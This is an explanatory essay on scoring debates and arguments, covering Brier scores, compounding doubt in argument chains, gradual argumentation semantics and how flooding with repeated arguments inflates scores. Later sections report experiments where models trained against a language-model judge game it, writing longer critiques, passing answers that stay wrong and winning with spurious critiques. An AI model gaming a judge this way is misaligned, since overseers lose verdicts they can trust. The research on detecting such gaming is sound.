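Many forecasting questions eventually have a known answer, so one can reward debaters for accurate forecasts instead of for winning. This requires a proper scoring rule, under which people expect their best score when they report what they believe. The forecasting framework uses the Brier score, the average of (F − o)², where F is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. For someone who believes the chance is 0.7, the expected penalty is (F − 0.7)² + 0.21, which is lowest at F = 0.7. The absolute error |F − o| isn't proper. With the same belief, its expected value is 0.42 for a forecast of 0.7 but only 0.30 for a forecast of 1, so it rewards exaggeration.

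In a debate, one could reward each debater by the amount their argument improves the judge's Brier score. Suppose the judge starts at 0.5 and an argument moves the judge to 0.7. The debater gains 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16 if the event happens and loses 0.49 − 0.25 = 0.24 if it doesn't. If the debater believes the chance is 0.6, the expected gain is zero. Moving the judge only to 0.6 would give an expected gain of 0.01, the highest possible. A debater rewarded for winning would try to push the judge as close to 1 as possible.

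The Brier score can also test whether strengths work as probabilities. One would collect claims that have since been settled, treat each claim's strength as a forecast that the claim is true, and compute the score. If true claims tend to rank above false ones but the numbers are too high or too low, one could use part of the data to fit a curve that converts strengths into probabilities, and check it on the rest.

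The forecasting framework weights each participant's contribution to the group forecast by 1 − b, where b is their past Brier score. These weights separate good forecasters from uninformative ones only slightly. Someone who always answers 50 per cent has a Brier score of 0.25 and a weight of 0.75, while a perfect forecaster has a weight of 1.

Blocking forecasts can also weaken the incentive to be honest. If Alice believes that the chance is 30 per cent but her votes allow nothing below 37.5 per cent, she can change her votes until the system accepts her forecast. The Brier score would reward the forecast if it proved accurate, and nothing would penalise the false votes. If the system warned her but still accepted the forecast, she would have no need to cast false votes, and the warning would show that her reasons and her forecast didn't match.

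## Long chains of uncertain steps

Forecasts, like many other conclusions that people debate, often depend on several steps that must all hold. Even if each step is fairly safe, the doubts build up. Probability theory sets exact limits on how much, but the usual gradual semantics don't stay within them.

### How doubts add up

If a conclusion needs every step and the steps are independent, its probability is the product of the steps' probabilities. Ten steps at 0.9 each give 0.35, and twenty at 0.95 each give 0.36.

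Adams and Levine define the uncertainty of a proposition as the probability that it is false, and state that the uncertainty of a validly drawn conclusion can't exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties. This bound holds whether or not the premises are independent, because a valid argument's conclusion can be false only when at least one premise is false, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false.

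The table compares this guarantee with the product and with the probability of the least certain step, which is the highest probability possible for a conclusion that needs every step.

| Steps | Guaranteed by the sum | Product | Least certain step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 at 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 9 at 0.999 and 1 at 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 10 at 0.9 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 20 at 0.95 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.95 |

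The sum of the uncertainties is informative only when it is less than 1. When the sum is small, subtracting it from 1 gives nearly the same result as multiplying the steps' probabilities, so it matters little whether the steps are independent. For ten steps with a probability of 0.9 each, independence matters a great deal, because the conclusion's probability can range from 0, if exactly one step always fails, to 0.9, if all the steps hold or fail together.

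When the steps do depend on each other, one has to assess each step on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

P(A₁ and A₂ and A₃ …) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × P(A₃ given A₁ and A₂) …

Suppose a vaccine has a 0.5 probability of passing its trial. Regulators will approve it with probability 0.9 if it passes and never if it fails, so its overall probability of approval is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. This is also the probability that it both passes and is approved. Multiplying the probability of passing by the overall probability of approval gives 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225, which is half the correct answer.

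A conclusion can also be true even though the argument for it fails. Suppose the probability that nine premises all hold is 0.39, and the conclusion has a probability of 0.9 if they do. The conclusion's probability is then at least 0.35, but it could be as high as 0.96, because we don't know how probable the conclusion is when a premise fails. With a single premise at 0.9, the range would be only 0.81 to 0.91. *Degradation in Probability Logic* studies this widening for several forms of inference. A long argument therefore gives little reason to believe its conclusion, but that doesn't show the conclusion is improbable.

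### Weakest link and last link

Some philosophers reject multiplying the probabilities of the steps. Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, defends the weakest-link principle, under which an argument is as strong as its least certain premise or inference. His main reason is that people rightly draw conclusions from many uncertain premises. For example, an engineer will use a hundred independent measurements to work out the size of a bridge girder. If each is 99 per cent reliable, the chance that all are right is only 0.37, so on the probabilistic view the engineer wouldn't be justified in relying on them together.

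Pollock concludes that valid deduction from justified premises must yield a justified conclusion, however many premises there are. He then extends the principle to uncertain inferences. If P is a good but not conclusive reason for Q, one can suppose P, infer Q, and so get the conditional "if P, then Q", which is as strong as the reason. The rest of the argument is deduction from the premises and these conditionals, so the argument is as strong as the weakest of them.

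The girder example is weaker than it looks, because an engineer doesn't need all hundred measurements to be right. A girder with a safety margin will hold even if a few are slightly off. If any single wrong measurement would make the design fail, a 63 per cent chance of at least one error would be a good reason not to build it.

Lotteries are a harder problem for the weakest-link principle. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, each ticket will almost certainly lose. Under the principle, the conclusion that every ticket will lose would be just as strong, although it is certainly false. Pollock avoids this by letting the arguments about individual tickets defeat each other, because if all the other tickets lose, the remaining one must win. As a result, nobody is justified in believing that their own ticket will lose.

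Pollock's degrees of justification aren't meant to be probabilities, so none of this makes the principle inconsistent. But a judge who used it to estimate how likely a conclusion is would always get the most optimistic answer in the table, and would give a chain of a thousand steps at 0.9 each the same score as a single step at 0.9.

The last-link rule ignores even more, because it compares arguments by their last uncertain inference, and by their premises only if every inference is certain. This can suit a conflict between legal rules. Suppose one rule requires a hotel to evict guests who smoke and another protects guests who have paid in advance. Once a court has found that the guest smoked, only the ranking of the two rules matters. Using the last-link rule to decide whether the guest smoked would be a mistake, because an argument that started from a rumour could win if its final step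 was strong.

### Why a chain of supports doesn't weaken

The natural way to draw a chain in a QBAF is to have each step support the next. Suppose the first argument, the leaf, has a strength of 0.9 and every later argument has a base score of 0.5. The last row of the table is for a chain in which each later step instead holds with probability 0.9 if the step before it holds, and can't hold otherwise.

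| Rule | 1 step above the leaf | 2 steps | 3 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 0.95 | 0.975 | 0.988 | 0.9999 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| MLP-based | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Euler-based | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Product of required steps | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.31 |

Under DF-QuAD, each step halves the remaining distance to 1, so a debater can make a claim look nearly certain by adding steps before it. The other three rules lower the strength at first, but it soon settles at a value that depends on the base scores and not on the leaf. Under quadratic energy, a leaf of 0.1 leads to strengths of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.63, and then to the same 0.65.

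Refuting the leaf completely makes almost no difference either. When the leaf's strength is 0, the tenth step still has a strength of 0.999 under DF-QuAD and 0.65 under quadratic energy. If the leaf was a premise that everything else depended on, the opponent has refuted the whole case, yet the score has barely changed.

The two new rules from Alfano and colleagues don't help. When an argument has one supporter and no attackers, the rules' aggregate equals the ordinary sum, so modified quadratic energy gives the same values as the quadratic energy row. With γ = 1 and base scores of 0.5, drl gives the same values as the DF-QuAD row.

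This happens because all these rules treat a supporter as extra evidence for an argument that already has some credibility of its own, its base score. Extra evidence can only help, and losing it only returns the argument to that score. But an argument that loses a required premise should have no credibility left.

### Making a premise required

DF-QuAD can reproduce the product for a single chain. If every later argument has a base score of 0 and every support arrow has a weight of 0.9, each strength is 0.9 times the one before, and the tenth step has a strength of 0.31.

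Treating premises as separate supporters doesn't work when a claim needs all of them. For example, the claim that the reading programme will raise scores in a new district needs the trial to be sound, the district's schools to resemble those in the trial, and the teachers to use the programme properly. If each premise has a strength of 0.9, read as a probability, and the premises are independent, the probability that all three hold is 0.73. But DF-QuAD gives the claim a score of 0.9995 if it has a base score of 0.5 and the premises are entered as three separate supporters. If the opponent shows that the teachers won't use the programme properly, the other two premises still give the claim 0.995.

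Joint support lets one arrow start from a set of arguments, so the graph can distinguish premises that are needed together from reasons that could each support the conclusion alone. The modeller can then multiply the strengths of the premises that are needed together. In Pollock's inference graphs, for example, each support link runs from the whole set of premises that an inference uses, and a second argument for the same conclusion gets its own node.

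Replacing each required premise with an objection that denies it can give the same number without a new kind of arrow. If the claim has a base score of 1 and three attackers of strength 0.1 each, DF-QuAD gives it 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73. Quadratic energy gives 0.92, so the method depends on DF-QuAD's multiplication.

Structured argumentation represents the premises and inferences inside each argument. *Intrinsic Argument Strength in Structured Argumentation* (Spaans, 2021) gives each premise and inference a weight and combines the weights into a strength for the whole argument, which can then serve as its base score in a graph of attacks. In one example, an argument has a premise that is certain, an inference from it with weight 1/4, another premise with weight 1/2, and a final inference that is certain. Multiplying the weights gives a strength of 1/8, while taking the lowest weight, the weakest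 link, gives 1/4.

Spaans also tests the two methods against 13 principles. The product satisfies all of them except the one that requires the weakest-link value. The weakest link fails four others, including the principle that adding a doubtful premise should lower an argument's strength. Spaans mentions a third option, max(0, x + y − 1), which gives 0 in the example. For two steps, this is the value that Adams and Levine's sum guarantees.

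The product method treats repeated uses of a premise as independent, so a premise with a value of 0.9 that appears in three branches lowers the argument's strength to 0.73 instead of 0.9. DF-QuAD also assumes independence when objections share a reply. Spaans worries that an uncertain argument is penalized twice, because its uncertainty lowers its base score and also allows attacks against it.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

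Multiplying probabilities can also make an outcome look too unlikely. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a probability of 50 per cent, and put Trump's overall chance at 2 per cent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, used this as an example of what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put it at 74 per cent.

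Yudkowsky identifies three errors behind such estimates.

- People multiply probabilities that aren't properly conditional. Somebody who imagines Trump at stage five has to imagine a world in which Trump has already won four times, and people revise their views too little when the surprise is only hypothetical.
- People overlook other routes to the outcome, so some of the stages may not be necessary.
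- People avoid extreme probabilities. If they give 0.95 to twenty stages that each deserve 0.99, the product is 0.36 instead of 0.82. A motivated sceptic can therefore make anything look unlikely by listing more stages.

Yudkowsky's harshest example of the multiple-stage fallacy was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he had left out other routes because one was by far the most likely. He also wanted to see whether the method had proved useful elsewhere before anyone called it a fallacy. One commenter objected that the name blurs the difference between breaking an event into stages and doing it badly. Another quoted a participant in a forecasting tournament who said that the best forecasters used the method all the time.

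These replies are right about the arithmetic, which gives a correct result if the inputs are correct. But a third commenter showed how hard it is to get the inputs right. Kaufman gave only about a 3 per cent chance that a person would be frozen and kept frozen successfully. If that did happen, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become large and successful, which would also raise most of the later probabilities. It is hard to adjust about thirty estimates for such explanations.

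Listing fewer steps helps. Kaufman's later model dropped the steps that were very likely to succeed, because including them adds no insight and slightly low estimates for them make the overall probability too low. In a debate, the opponent can also ask which steps would still be doubtful if all the earlier ones had succeeded.

The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone makes an event look likely by listing many alternative routes to it. Ten independent routes with a 10 per cent chance each give a 65 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. If the true chance of each route is 2 per cent, the combined chance is 18 per cent.

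### Parallel lines of argument

Alternative routes are also the legitimate way to strengthen a conclusion that rests on a long chain. A single line of argument with ten steps, each with probability 0.9, gives the conclusion a probability of about 0.35. With two such lines, independent of each other and each sufficient for the conclusion, the probability rises to 0.58, and with five it is 0.88.

Giving each step a second independent ground strengthens the conclusion more than adding a second complete chain. If either ground is enough to support its step, the probability of each of the ten steps rises from 0.9 to 0.99, and that of the whole chain rises to 0.90. Two complete chains have the same number of parts but reach only 0.58, because a single failure breaks a whole chain.

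Both calculations are wrong if the lines fail for the same reasons. Two lines that always hold or fail together give no higher probability than one. If they share only their first step, the probability falls slightly, to 0.56, but adding more lines that depend on that step can never raise it above 0.9. If the two lines share their first five steps, the probability falls to 0.49.

Pollock doubts that separate reasons add up at all, and gives a conclusion the strength of its strongest argument. In his example, two people each report that the president of Fredonia has been assassinated. Their agreement makes the report more credible in a community where people speak independently, but less credible in one where people tend to confirm each other's statements only when they are lying. The combined strength therefore depends on more than the two separate strengths. But the example doesn't justify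 using the maximum, which is too low in the first community and too high in the second.

### Confidence in safety cases

Engineers face these problems when they write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied an existing method for assessing safety cases to the claim that an AI system cannot cause serious harm through cyberattacks. In this method, described in the manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020), engineers record possible defeaters, meaning doubts about any part of the case, and use those records when judging their confidence.

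One part of the safety case claims that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the AI offline within seven days of the attack first appearing. This claim rests on three subclaims, about monitoring, revising the safety case and an emergency protocol. The subclaims imply the seven-day limit only if we add the premise that the three activities follow one another without delay. Stating this premise makes the argument valid but adds another step that can fail. If each part independently has a 0.95 probability of holding, the probability that all of them hold is 0.86 with three parts and 0.81 with four.

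Barrett and colleagues calculated that a fragment with seven components would need 99.3 per cent confidence in each component to reach an overall confidence of 95 per cent. They got the same figure whether they multiplied the probabilities or added up the doubts, because the doubts are so small. By the same calculation, a case with 70 components would need 99.93 per cent for each.

Few judgements about future events deserve such confidence. Barrett and colleagues estimated how likely each of eight defeaters was to hold up by using language models as the experts in a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel gives and revises estimates. Seven estimates fell between 62 and 73 per cent, and the other was 19 per cent. Repeated runs gave similar figures, but this consistency does not show that the procedure is accurate.

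If the eight defeaters were independent, the chance that none of them holds up would be about 0.03 per cent. Yudkowsky's warnings apply to this calculation because the estimates cluster in the middle of the range, several of the doubts could have a common cause, such as pressure on the staff who run the tests, and Barrett and colleagues expect further work to remove or reduce most of them. The low figure is a reason to do that work, but it is a poor estimate of the risk.

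Barrett and colleagues note that their result assumes independent components that are all necessary, and that several diverse sub-arguments for one claim might help. The gain could be large. If each of the seven components had two independent sub-arguments, either one sufficient, each sub-argument would need only 91.5 per cent confidence. But if each component also had a 2 per cent chance of a fault that defeats both sub-arguments, the overall confidence would stay below 87 per cent.

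To judge whether a second piece of evidence E₂ is diverse enough to help, they use a consequence of Bayes' rule:

P(C given E₁ and E₂) / P(C given E₁) = P(E₂ given C and E₁) / P(E₂ given E₁)

The second piece of evidence helps most if it is likely when the claim C is true and unlikely when C is false, even given E₁. Suppose C is the claim that a system is safe, and a first test has raised its probability to 0.8. Passing a different kind of test, which a safe system passes with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2, raises it to about 0.95. Passing the first test again leaves it at about 0.80, because a system that passed once would pass again with probability 0.98 if safe and 0.95 if unsafe.

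A developer can also gain confidence by claiming less. "The system poses no cyber risk" is harder to support than a claim that harm above some amount has at most a stated probability. But the decision-maker must then judge whether that probability is acceptable.

Practitioners mostly distrust such numbers. In interviews with 19 of them that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 had negative views of quantitative methods and one had a positive view. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, recommend using the totals only to compare versions of an argument or to find where more work would help most. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes an alternative that replaces multiplication with counting. Baconian probabilities record how many of the known defeaters the engineers have resolved, such as 6 out of 7. The count doesn't shrink to a meaningless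 fraction as the case grows, but it gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one, so a case that scores 6 out of 7 may still have a fatal flaw.

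## Winning by adding many weak or repeated arguments

Several independent arguments rightly make a conclusion more credible than one does. But most gradual semantics also raise a conclusion's score when its support is fifty trivial remarks, or one argument in several wordings, because an argument graph doesn't record which arguments overlap. Flooding means using such arguments to raise or lower a score. It is a particular worry in AI debate because a language model can write fifty arguments almost as easily as five.

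### How volume adds up

Suppose a claim has a base score of 0.5 and no attackers. DF-QuAD gives fifty supporters of strength 0.1 a combined strength of 1 − 0.9⁵⁰ = 0.995, which is more than a single supporter of strength 0.9 contributes. Three wordings of the same argument, each of strength 0.6, combine to 1 − 0.4³ = 0.94. The table gives the claim's final strength. Its last column pairs the quadratic influence function with "top", which counts only the strongest argument on each side.

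| Supporters | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy | MLP-based | Euler-based | Top, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Fifty of 0.1 | 0.997 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| One of 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| The same one in three wordings | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.63 |

Many weak supporters can also outweigh a strong attacker. Ten supporters of strength 0.1 outweigh an attacker of strength 0.9 under the three additive rules, and 22 do so under DF-QuAD.

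These scores can be right. Fifty independent pieces of evidence, each slightly more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, may well justify near certainty. But the claim gets the same score if all fifty come from one source.

### Why a duplicate pays

The problem doesn't depend on the details of these formulas. Take any rule that satisfies anonymity, directionality and strict monotony, which means that an extra supporter with positive strength always raises the strength of a target below 1. Suppose that, in a graph without cycles, an argument y has strength above 0 and its only outgoing arrow is its support for a claim c.

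1. Add a copy, y′, with the same base score and the same incoming arrows as y, and let it support c.
2. Swapping the names y and y′ leaves the new graph unchanged, so by anonymity the two have the same strength.
3. By directionality, y keeps the strength it had before, so y′ also has a strength above 0.
4. By strict monotony, c is now stronger than it was.

The debater can repeat this as often as they like. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) points out that quadratic energy is strictly monotonic and DF-QuAD is not. This gives DF-QuAD little protection, because for a claim with a base score between 0 and 1, an extra supporter still has an effect unless another supporter already has a strength of exactly 1.

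When arguments are only accepted or rejected, duplicates bring no advantage. Maher (2020), in *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation*, studies a game in which two players with private arguments take turns adding some of them to a shared graph. One wants a particular argument accepted, the other wants to prevent this, and a player who can't achieve their aim on their turn loses. Maher proves that a player never gains by adding more arguments than the aim requires, because the player can always add the others later. Adding unnecessary arguments can also hurt the player. In one example, a player raises two objections where one would do, and the extra objection defeats a reply that the player needs on the next turn.

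A graded rule has to give up one of the conditions in the proof to stop duplicate arguments from helping the side that adds them. It can either give some extra arguments no credit or use information that is not in the graph.

### Counting only the strongest argument

Under the max-based rule and "top", fifty weak arguments on one side have no more effect than the strongest of them would alone. The drawback is that separate pieces of evidence don't add to each other either.

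In an example from *Inferring Attack Relations for Gradual Semantics* (Oren and Yun, 2022), the claim that some old tomatoes may be rotten has a base score of 0.9 and faces two objections. The first, with a strength of 0.7, is that the tomatoes were in the fridge. The second is that a friend ate one this morning and it tasted fine, but this has a strength of only 0.44 because the friend is a poor judge of tomatoes. The h-categorizer lowers the claim's score to 0.42. The max-based rule lowers it to 0.53, the same score it would give without the second objection.

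This defence also only partly works if the base scores are noisy. Suppose a language model scores each wording of an argument somewhere between 0.4 and 0.8, with every value equally likely. A debater who submits one wording gets 0.6 on average, while a debater who submits fifty gets 0.79 on average, even though only the highest-scoring wording counts.

### Discounting overlap

The other option is to make the rule account for similarity between arguments. Amgoud, Bonzon and colleagues (2018), in *Gradual Semantics Accounting for Similarity between Arguments*, were thinking of online debates in which one person repeats an argument under several false identities. They propose three extensions of the h-categorizer. The most useful one for this purpose ranks an argument's attackers from strongest to weakest, multiplies each attacker's strength by its novelty (1 minus its overlap with the stronger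 attackers), and uses the sum of these products in place of the ordinary sum of strengths.

The paper's example is a real exchange about immortality, in which three arguments attack a claim with a base score of 1. The first, of strength 1, is that nobody has ever lived to 150. The second, of strength 0.75, gives biological reasons for a finite life and overlaps with the first by half. The third, of strength 0.33, is that everybody in history has died. It overlaps with the other two by 0.91, so only 9 per cent of its strength counts. The claim's score is 1 / (1 + 1 + 0.375 + 0.03) = 0.42, compared with 0.32 under the ordinary h-categorizer.

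Amgoud and colleagues object to merging the first and third arguments, which would be simpler, because the two aren't quite the same. A fourth participant replied that a possibility approaching zero still isn't zero. This answers the third argument, which says that the possibility keeps shrinking, but it doesn't clearly answer the first. If the two were merged, the reply would attack both.

Their other two methods average the strengths of similar attackers. Suppose one attacker of strength 1 lowers a target from 1 to 0.5. If someone adds an exact paraphrase of the attacker with a strength of only 0.15, both averaging methods raise the target to 0.63. A debater could therefore reduce the effect of an opponent's best objection by adding a weak paraphrase of it. Amgoud and colleagues defend averaging where base scores come from votes, since two similar arguments may then differ only in how provocatively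 they are worded. But in a contest between two trained debaters, ignoring the weaker copy is safer.

In *A General Setting for Gradual Semantics Dealing with Similarity*, Amgoud and David (2021) discount similar arguments in a separate step before aggregation. In their example, three arguments for lowering taxes attack a fourth argument, and all four have base scores of 1. The first promises better living standards. The second promises a better quality of life, which they count as the same point. The third promises better healthcare and social justice, and overlaps with each of the other two by α. The ordinary h-categorizer gives the target a strength of 1/4. Their rule gives it 1/(3 − α), or 0.4 if α is 0.5, which is the same strength it would have without the repeated argument. One of the older averaging methods gives 1/(3.5 − α), or 0.33 for the same α, so an exact repeat still weakens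 the target.

Their rule discounts each argument by its greatest similarity to any argument ranked before it. Exact copies therefore add nothing, but copies that differ slightly still add a little. Suppose a debater submits fifty wordings of an argument of strength 0.6, and every two wordings have a similarity of 0.95. The first counts in full and each of the others adds 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, for a total of 2.07. Three unrelated arguments of the same strength would total only 1.8. Measuring overlap with the whole set of earlier arguments could prevent this, provided the fiftieth wording counts as fully covered by the first 49.

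Both papers take the similarities between arguments as given, but obtaining them is the hard part. Amgoud and colleagues warn that very small differences in wording can change a text's meaning considerably. Conversely, debaters can repeat an argument by changing nearly every word and keeping the meaning. Work on similarity measures continues, for instance in *A Context-Sensitive Multi-Level Similarity Framework for First-Order Logic Arguments* (2026), but it deals with arguments written as logical formulas, whose premises are explicit. Even a perfect measure of similarity would miss some dependence between arguments, because two objections can make different points in different words and still rely on the same faulty audit.

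### Limits on number and length

A judge can also cap the number of arguments. If each supporting argument has strength 0.1, a cap of five reduces DF-QuAD's support total for a debater with fifty of them from 0.995 to 0.41, so debaters do best by submitting their five strongest arguments. The cap needs no measure of similarity, but the judge then scores a claim with fifty good reasons as if it had only five.

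A limit of one argument per turn can also make the wrong side win. In another of Maher's examples, the opponent makes one move that revives two earlier objections. The proponent has a conclusive answer to each but can give only one per turn, so the proponent can't restore the claim and loses.

Limiting the number of arguments encourages debaters to pack several points into one, so the length of each argument has to be limited too. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to persuade a language-model judge that solutions to mathematics problems were wrong. In early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards longer text. Limits of up to 150 words, with a penalty proportional to the excess, stopped this. Kenton and colleagues regard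 the limits as a stopgap, since a critic that has found a real error may need more than 150 words to explain it.

### Ratios and budgets

The ratio-based aggregate of Alfano and colleagues shrinks the difference between the two sides of a contested claim, but it has no effect when many weak arguments are added on one side and there are none on the other. Under modified quadratic energy, fifty supporters with a strength of 0.1 each still raise a claim's strength from 0.5 to 0.98.

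Adding equally strong arguments to both sides of a dispute pulls a claim back towards its base score, which helps whichever side that score favours. In the paper's example, two full-strength attackers lower a claim from its base score of 1 to 0.2. Under the same rule, adding five supporters and five equally strong attackers raises it to 0.9, although attackers still outnumber supporters by two. An opponent who answers each of the proponent's five new supporters with one equally strong objection therefore loses nearly everything gained before. To keep the claim at 0.2 or below, the opponent would need nine new objections. Dividing by the number of arguments on the larger side, instead of the total number, reduces the effect, but the claim still rises to 0.75.

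Flooding also works against an inconsistency budget. If complaints about late scores weigh 1 each and the budget is 10, the judge can ignore ten of them, but an eleventh defeats the reading trial outright. The same budget would let the judge ignore a charge of fabrication. Lowering the weight of each complaint to 0.1 only raises the number needed to 101, which a language model can easily write.

### Debaters who choose their arguments

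The examples so far assume that a debater notices the opportunity and uses it. In *Multiagent Dynamics of Gradual Argumentation Semantics*, Dupuis de Tarlé, Bonzon and Maudet (2022) simulated debates among agents who pick arguments for their effect on the score. Seven agents debate an issue using a tree of 20 arguments, scored with the h-categorizer. Each agent knows a random part of the tree, and its opinion is the score that this part gives the issue. In every round, an agent who is unhappy with the public score can add one argument that brings the score closer to its opinion. The agents may then learn one another's arguments, and in most of the simulations they are more likely to learn those that suit them.

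They ran 1,000 debates for each hypothesis. Agents who knew more arguments at the start ended up closer to the final score, with a correlation of −0.41 between the number of arguments and the final distance. Having clones, meaning other agents with the same arguments and opinion, helped less, with a correlation of −0.29. Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues explain that the public graph contains each argument only once, so a crowd of poorly informed clones can do no more than one of them. A second version let the agents vote on arguments and set base scores by the share of votes in favour. The correlation for clones was then −0.24. (For knowledge, the paper prints the same figure to five decimals in both versions, which looks like a copying error.)

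Merging exact repeats therefore seems to work well against crowds. The simulation doesn't test new wordings, because its agents can't invent arguments. The agents also look only one move ahead. The finding about knowledge is partly reassuring, since an agent with more distinct arguments should have more influence, but it also means an agent that can produce more of them has an advantage.

How hard it is to plan a manipulation depends on the rule used to compute strengths. Oren and Yun studied the problem of deciding whether, given some arguments with base scores, there is a set of attacks that gives every argument a chosen strength. They proved that this is NP-complete under the h-categorizer and the card-based rule, while under the max-based rule a program can decide it in time proportional to the number of arguments. The proof for the h-categorizer turns a problem about sums into a graph.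 For example, to find which of the numbers 23, 94, 1, 37 and 40 add up to 100, one creates an argument for each number, with a small strength proportional to that number, and asks which of these arguments must attack a target to lower its strength from 1 to exactly 0.96059. The answer is the arguments for 23, 37 and 40.

NP-completeness gives a debate little protection because it concerns the hardest cases. A claim with 20 possible attackers has only about a million sets of attacks, which a computer can check quickly. More importantly, the theorem is about hitting exact strengths, while a debater usually needs only to push a claim below a threshold or below a rival claim. If the available attackers are separate, unanswered arguments, adding all of them weakens the claim as much as any selection could, so the debater doesn't need to search.

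### Training debaters against a language-model judge

Training can produce these tactics by trial and error, even if the debater doesn't plan them. Three experiments from 2026 measured whether optimising against a language-model judge makes answers more persuasive without making them more accurate. All three used tasks with checkable answers, so the researchers could compare the judge's verdicts with the correct answers.

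*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports the starkest result. A small model was trained by self-play on school mathematics problems, with a judge's approval as its reward. Over 1,319 test questions, the share of answers the judge passed rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20 per cent. A control run used the same method and data but rewarded the model for matching the right answer. The judge's pass rate hardly moved and accuracy rose by 3 percentage points, so the inflated pass rate came from rewarding the judge's approval. Adding more judges would not have been a reliable fix. After the first round, judges from three model families unanimously accepted 255 answers that they had not unanimously accepted before, including 117 that none of them had accepted. The gap between pass rate and accuracy was much smaller, between 9 and 13 points,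 when the model reasoned step by step and was already right on most questions.

Kenton and colleagues tested whether training a solver against a critic improves its accuracy. The solver was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model trained on competition mathematics, with the smaller Flash Lite as a fixed judge. Its reward was the share of eight judge votes in its favour. When the solver trained without a critic, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, limited in length as described above, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent instead of 72.6 and then stayed near its peak. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of each batch on the solver, so slower training may explain some of the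 stability, but it would not explain the higher peak.

The critic can learn to mislead. Kenton and colleagues describe concurrent work by Wells and co-authors in which the solver's accuracy also rose, but the critic increasingly won with spurious critiques.

Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate, selected from a model's outputs instead of training it. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, and a weaker model judged the resulting debates. The researchers then calculated what happens when a debater submits whichever of several attempts the judge scored highest. On programming problems, when there was no critic, choosing from more attempts raised the solution's win rate but lowered its accuracy. On visual puzzles, it raised accuracy by 20 points. Adding a critic reversed the drop in accuracy on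 the programming problems, but also selecting the most persuasive critiques made no clear difference.

A debate also gives the judge more text, so Arcadia Alignment compared debate with a solver working alone with a thinking budget as long as the longest debate. Debate still did better on the programming problems and puzzles, which suggests that the content of the criticism mattered there, not just its volume. The extra thinking did better on formal proofs. Unlike training, selection can't find and reinforce a trick that works on every question, so this method could easily fail to reveal problems like the ever-longer critiques that Kenton and colleagues saw.

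In these experiments the judge scored the text directly. A system that computes strengths from a graph would let a debater optimise both the base score of each argument and the number of arguments. Base scores are a risk even without training. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models persuade best when they defend what they believe, but that defending the opposite view can lead them to write more elaborate, higher-quality arguments. If a system sets base scores by how well an argument is written, the side that the model thinks is wrong may start with an advantage.

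## Crediting a graded verdict to individual arguments

One strong supporter or fifty weak ones can raise a claim's strength close to 1, and a judge who sees only the final number can't tell which arguments produced it. Contribution functions divide the credit among the arguments, but they define contribution in different ways and can give very different values on the same graph. A contribution of 0.2 can mean that the claim would be 0.2 weaker without the argument, that 0.2 is the argument's share of a joint effect, or that the claim's strength changes at a rate of 0.2 as the argument's base score changes.

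### Four contribution functions

*Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs* (Kampik, Potyka and colleagues, 2024) compares four functions on graphs without cycles. Let c be the claim, x another argument, σ(c) the claim's strength in the full graph, and σ₋ₓ(c) its strength after we delete x and all its arrows.

- Removal: σ(c) − σ₋ₓ(c).
- Intrinsic removal: σ₀(c) − σ₋ₓ(c), where σ₀(c) is the claim's strength when we delete only the arrows into x. This discounts whatever x's own attackers and supporters did to it.
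- Gradient: ∂σ(c)/∂τ(x), the rate at which the claim's strength changes with x's base score.
- Shapley value: Σ |B|!(n − |B| − 1)!/n! · (σ_B∪{x}(c) − σ_B(c)). The sum runs over all sets B of arguments that leave out c and x, n is the number of arguments other than c, and σ_B(c) is the claim's strength when the graph contains only c and B.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's gains among its members. If we start with the claim alone and add the other arguments one at a time, the Shapley value of an argument x is the change in the claim's strength when we add x, averaged over all possible orders.

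In one of the paper's examples, an objection attacks a claim and a piece of evidence supports the objection. All three have a base score of 0.5. Under DF-QuAD, the evidence raises the objection's strength to 0.75, and the objection then lowers the claim's strength to 0.125, which is 0.375 below its base score.

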